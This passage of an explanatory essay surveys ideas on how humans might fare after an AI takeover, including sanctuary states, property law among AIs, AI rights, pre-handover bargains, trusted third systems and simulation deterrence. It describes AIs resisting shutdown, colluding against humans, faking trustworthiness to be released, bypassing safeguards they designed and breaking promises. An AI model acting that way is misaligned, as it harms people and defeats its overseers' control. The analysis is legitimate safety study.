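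Kokotajlo used France as an example of a state trying to hold out against an AI. He argued that power grids and networks that resisted hacking might save France from a sudden total defeat, but that to prevent the AI from winning the war, it would have to beat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

A sanctuary may not need to be able to defeat an attacker. Zimbabwe sheltered Mengistu Haile Mariam for decades without having to defeat Ethiopia. France would only need to ensure that an attacker would lose more than it could gain, and its nuclear weapons might do that for a while. But an AI-run economy that kept expanding could reduce the attacker's losses every year. France would then need comparably capable AI to defend itself, and would have to be sure that this AI was aligned.

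Of the conditions for a guarantor described earlier, the easiest for a human government to meet would be having its own reasons to protect people. It would be less certain to stay beyond the attacker's reach. It might also depend on AI-run countries for computer chips, medicines or fuel, and those countries could demand that it close its borders in return. Togo gave up Paul-Henri Damiba to a neighbour that had much less power over it than those countries would have over such a government.

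If such a state could refuse those demands and survive, power would not have passed entirely to AI. The state's people would be in something like Thompson's first case, where humans can still penalize an ASI that steals from them. People elsewhere would be in one of the later cases unless the state could take them in. France, with about 68 million inhabitants, could shelter only a small fraction of the world's eight billion people.

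## Whether law, prior safeguards or distant civilizations could protect humans

Most people could not move to a state like France, so they would need protection where they already lived. That protection might come from a legal system that the AIs needed for themselves, a safeguard that humans set up before losing power, or a distant civilization whose approval an AI had reason to seek.

### Property law among AIs

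In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable machines to retiring abroad. A pensioner who has to choose a new country has few skills to sell there, so he looks for people he likes, low prices and protection from thieves, and has little reason to care what his neighbours value. Once machines can do everything better than people, Hanson argues, humans will be in the same position and will live off what they own. In so rich a world, even a modest income could buy a comfortable life. This depends on the AIs keeping the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

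The AIs would have to enforce that law, and they might do so out of self-interest. An AI that helped to rob humans would show that owners can lose their property to anyone strong enough to take it. Suppose ten AIs each own 9.8 percent of everything and humans own the other 2 percent. If the AIs divided the humans' share equally, each would own 10 percent. But an AI would lose on average if the precedent raised its chance of being robbed of everything by more than 2 percentage points. Even a slight fear of setting a precedent could therefore protect humans, because they would own so little.

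But the AIs could agree on an exception for humans, which would remove that fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a historical example in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. European powers broke some of their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. The colonists' own property law survived these breaches because everyone could see whom the exception covered. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some Europeans mostly kept their treaties, and some of those tribes still exist.

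Hanson's argument also holds only if there are several AIs with reason to fear one another. A reader commented on his post that the argument would fail if a single power came to dominate, so the law would have to prevent that too. If the AIs colluded against humans, the effect would be the same.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson points out that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live with strangers. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted humans to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept this, since his argument matters most if humans fail to build such an AI.

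### Contracts between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that humans, while they still control the law, let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They are considering misaligned AIs at least as capable as humans. Under present law, such an AI belongs to its developer, which would rather own a system that shares more of the developer's goals. The AI therefore expects the developer to shut it down or reprogram it, and tries to prevent that. Each side does best by attacking first, although both would prefer peace.

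Salib and Goldstein rely on many small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, to discourage humans and AIs from attacking each other. Both sides gain from each exchange, and whoever attacks gives up all the later ones. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave the victim unable to sue. A human promise never to switch off an AI would also be hard to believe, since humans would gain by breaking it.

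At first, human courts would enforce these contracts. To the objection that law makes no difference because the strong obey it only when it suits them, Salib and Goldstein reply that law governs the judges, police and company managers whose decisions could otherwise start the conflict. No company is likely to give an obsolete AI a bank account unless the law requires it. Law can also help each side predict what the other will do. Once trade is possible, Salib and Goldstein's model has two stable outcomes. Both sides keep the peace or both attack, depending on what each expects from the other. Granting AIs rights would publicly signal that humans intended to cooperate.

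Salib and Goldstein illustrate the value of peace with a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect an average of 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so it would prefer any settlement that gave it more. The first row below is their example, and the other rows show what happens as the AI grows stronger.

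| AI's chance of winning | Resources the war destroys | What the AI expects from war | Most it would leave humans to avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Certain | None | 100% | Nothing |

Trade makes peace more valuable to the AI than these figures suggest, as long as the AI gains by leaving some work to humans, as in Thompson's model. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be very powerful before it preferred war, but they accept that its incentive to keep the peace would eventually disappear.

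Even 2 percent might be plenty for humans, but an AI that accepted an equal division this year could demand a new one after it grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to an AI's rights. The AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it could not buy weapons or political influence. Regulators might require it to record how it used its computing power and to hand over copies of itself for inspection. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, since the breach might not yet have harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to reproduce, because a system that can copy itself could soon outnumber humans.

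These duties would help humans stay strong enough to enforce the law, but would not protect them once they could no longer enforce it. Salib and Goldstein say that if an AI becomes too powerful to need human cooperation, "we are dead either way", whether or not it has rights. In their model, rights at worst postpone a war that would otherwise begin at once. The delay could still harm humans if the AI used the time to get rich and became impossible to defeat.

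Their discussion of votes for AIs suggests how humans might live under laws enforced by AIs. Foreign companies and immigrants often have no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property and contracts become worthless. A government that did would lose the gains from dealing with them. Humans who still did useful work could hope for the same restraint, but Hanson's pensioners could not, because they have nothing to sell.

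### A bargain made before the handover

Humans might instead demand a promise while they could still switch the AI off, and let it grow into a superintelligence if it agreed to reserve a good share of the universe for them. They would be like a ruler who gives up his army to an opposition leader in return for a quiet retirement. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break such an agreement. People sometimes keep promises even when it hurts them because evolution gave them a dislike of cheating, and there is little reason to think training would give an AI the same dislike. Once the AI was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise.

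Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a case in which the AI badly needs a deal with humans. A reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. They argue that the deal would fail even if the first AI could bind its future self, because humans could not distinguish an AI that had done so from one that was lying or mistaken about what it would later do.

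They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer knew that more than 80 percent of the cars worked, he could take the risk. But the sellers are cleverer than he is and can see that he knows nothing about cars, so they bring out the broken ones. A seller might be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. The buyer has to learn to recognise a working car, because needing one badly or collecting more promises won't improve his position.

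A developer therefore can't safely release an AI on the grounds that it seems 50 percent likely to keep its word and that those odds are better than the rival's. If the developer would release any AI that looked that trustworthy, the AI would only have to look trustworthy to be released. Once it became a superintelligence, it would see that its makers would have released it whether or not it was going to keep its word, so it would gain nothing by keeping the promise.

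The AI could offer tools for reading its thoughts, but humans could not be sure the tools worked. It could also help build safeguards, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to design a strong safeguard is clever enough to make it easy to bypass later. They accept that weaker AIs may keep their agreements, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they doubt that the superintelligence would feel bound by such a promise, just as most adults feel no duty to keep promises made at age four.

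This argument applies most strongly to an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. An AI that cared even slightly might keep a promise that required few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some human rulers have generously rewarded foreigners who helped them gain power.

A safeguard that humans designed and controlled would also avoid part of the argument. Salib and Goldstein mention the old practice of burning one's own crops in retreat. Humans could similarly prepare to blow up power stations and chip factories if an AI attacked. But humans need these too, so the AI might not believe the threat. It could also find and disable the explosives, or wait to attack until it had built factories elsewhere. At best, this would protect people only while the AI depended on what they could destroy.

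### A third system that both sides trust

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could make binding agreements with each other. Their institute, MIRI, studied programs that could read each other's source code before making a single choice to cooperate or cheat. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Another program can't win FairBot's cooperation by pretending to be cooperative, because FairBot looks for a proof in that program's code.

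Two superintelligences might also supervise the building of a third that both understood and trusted. They would then transfer their power to it a little at a time, so that neither lost much if the other stopped. If each starts with 50 units of power and hands over one unit at a time, the third system is as strong as either of them when each has given up a third of its power. When each has given up half, the third is as strong as both together, and after that it can enforce the agreement against them.

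Humans would be invited to take part only if they had some power of their own, such as control over chips the AIs needed. They would also have to understand the third system well enough to know what it would do after taking over. They could not leave this to the two superintelligences, which would each check that the new system did not secretly favour the other but would have no reason to correct a flaw that harmed only humans.

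A trustworthy AI could inspect the third system for humanity, but humans would first have to know which AI to trust. If they understood AI minds well enough to choose correctly, they could probably build a trustworthy guarantor themselves and would not need to bargain with the other two.

A system strong enough to restrain two superintelligences would be the new ruler. Its makers might only task it with preventing attacks on humans, but nobody could stop it from doing more. Humans could still live well under such a ruler, much as an exile can live well under a host that could hand him over at any time. But an exile can sometimes change hosts, while humans could not leave this system. Its goals would therefore have to be right at the start and remain right for as long as it ruled.

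### Whether an AI might fear a test

An AI that has taken over the world may not be sure that the world is real. A more advanced civilisation might be running it in a simulation to see how it treats humans. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how humans could give an AI good reason to worry about this.

The plan depends on people in some other world, or some other version of this one, who have built a safe superintelligence. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, and watch what each AI does after it takes over. An AI passes if it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs and alters itself so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do both before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators reward an AI that passes with ten real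 planets, while one that fails can expect, at best, a computer to run on.

An AI that took over the real Earth would not know whether it was in such a test. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and assigns probability p to being tested. It gains ten planets by sparing humans if it is in a test and loses one if it is not. It should therefore spare them if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

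The AI's estimate of p should depend on how often civilisations like ours succeed in building safe AI. Let q be that success rate, and suppose each successful civilisation runs N simulations and pays a reward of R in each. If sparing Earth costs a real AI C, it should do so when

qNR > (1 − q)C.

The total reward, NR, therefore has to exceed C(1 − q)/q, whether the simulators give a few AIs large rewards or many AIs small ones.

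C might be much larger than one planet. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth even if it had no use for the planet. Letting Earth's sunlight through would use only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The AI could lose far more through delay. Soares notes that extra energy might help it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of everything within reach.

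| How often civilisations succeed (q) | Total reward needed if sparing Earth costs one planet | Total reward needed if it costs three galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 4 planets | Over 12 galaxies |
| 1% | Over 99 planets | Over 297 galaxies |
| One in a million | About 1 million planets | About 3 million galaxies |
| One in 2⁷⁵ | About 38 billion trillion planets | More galaxies than are within reach |

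Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. At a success rate of 1 percent, even the larger requirement would take only about one part in 50 million of a successful civilisation's resources, and at one in a million it would take about one part in 5,000. The argument still works if the success rate is very low, but it fails if the rate is astronomically low.

### Soares's objections

The last row of the table comes from an objection by Soares, which Matolcsi quotes and answers. It concerns trade between branches of a quantum universe, where each possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branches. A person may be 20 percent confident that humanity will succeed without believing that it will succeed in a fifth of the branches starting from today, because the outcome may already be almost settled without the person knowing which way. If success would take 75 lucky events,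 each with an even chance, survivors in the few successful branches could hardly obtain a single star for humans in the others by trading everything they owned.

Matolcsi replies that the AI should also consider civilisations outside the branches that start from today. Civilisations that separated from ours 200 years ago, or that merely resemble it, could run the same tests, and some may be much more competent. This reply makes a success rate of one in 2⁷⁵ look far too low, though nobody knows the right figure.

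Soares also doubts that survivors would know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would not know which had destroyed the other worlds. This is a serious problem for trade between worlds that never meet, but a smaller one for Matolcsi's plan, because the simulators can see the AI they have tested and let it decide how to use its planets.

His third objection is that the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that a small minority could pay for the whole plan, and promises to contribute if he lives to see such a future. But the plan also has a commitment problem, because by the time the survivors are rich enough to pay, they are already safe and gain no further protection from paying a simulated AI. A real AI elsewhere can't see whether they pay, so it has to guess. The plan therefore works only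 if the survivors would pay out of loyalty to an old promise or concern for strangers, and the AI expects them to.

An AI may also wonder why simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. Matolcsi thinks that humanity's descendants are among the likeliest to simulate Earth, but other simulators might reward the opposite behaviour. An AI that sees a 20 percent chance of a test that rewards sparing humans with ten planets would spare them. If it also sees a 15 percent chance of a test that gives ten planets for seizing the Earth, sparing humans gains it 2 planets on average but loses it 2.15, so it seizes the Earth.

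Matolcsi lists several other ways the plan could fail. The AI might dismiss the idea, as many people do, or want something so cruel that no decent simulator would grant it. It might also kill many people while taking over. Each death would reduce its reward, but that would matter little to an AI racing rivals for control of the universe. Matolcsi quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions.

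### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a much wider range of distant parties. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that prevail across all of existence, such as advanced civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because our world may be a simulation and the universe may be infinite, or at least large enough to contain many advanced civilisations.

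Such beings could influence an AI that they could never reach. Suppose an AI here wants paperclips to exist everywhere, and a civilisation in a distant galaxy can predict its behaviour. The civilisation could decide to make paperclips only if it predicted that the AI would follow certain rules. An AI that understood this would have a reason to follow them. Bostrom adds that an AI might one day come within the host's direct reach, and that this possibility gives it another reason to behave well beforehand.

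The best hope for humans is that the host cares about people in places it does not control, or supports rules that protect the weak. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what those rules were, and might obey them out of self-interest even if it cared nothing for humans.

Bostrom thinks it may be wrong for humans to insist on their own interests, given how little they know compared with the host, and he does not argue that the rules would put humans first. The host might give more weight to civilisations with more energy or computing power, and humans would then count for very little. If most of its members were misaligned AIs that had ended up with the same goal, they might welcome another AI like themselves. They might also care more about whether a new AI cooperated with them and was content with a modest share of resources than about whether it served its makers.

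An AI might also keep humans alive because it expected to meet a civilisation that would trade something for them. How many it kept would depend on what that civilisation valued. One that cared about each person might trade for all eight billion, but one that wanted only to preserve or study the species might be satisfied with a few thousand.
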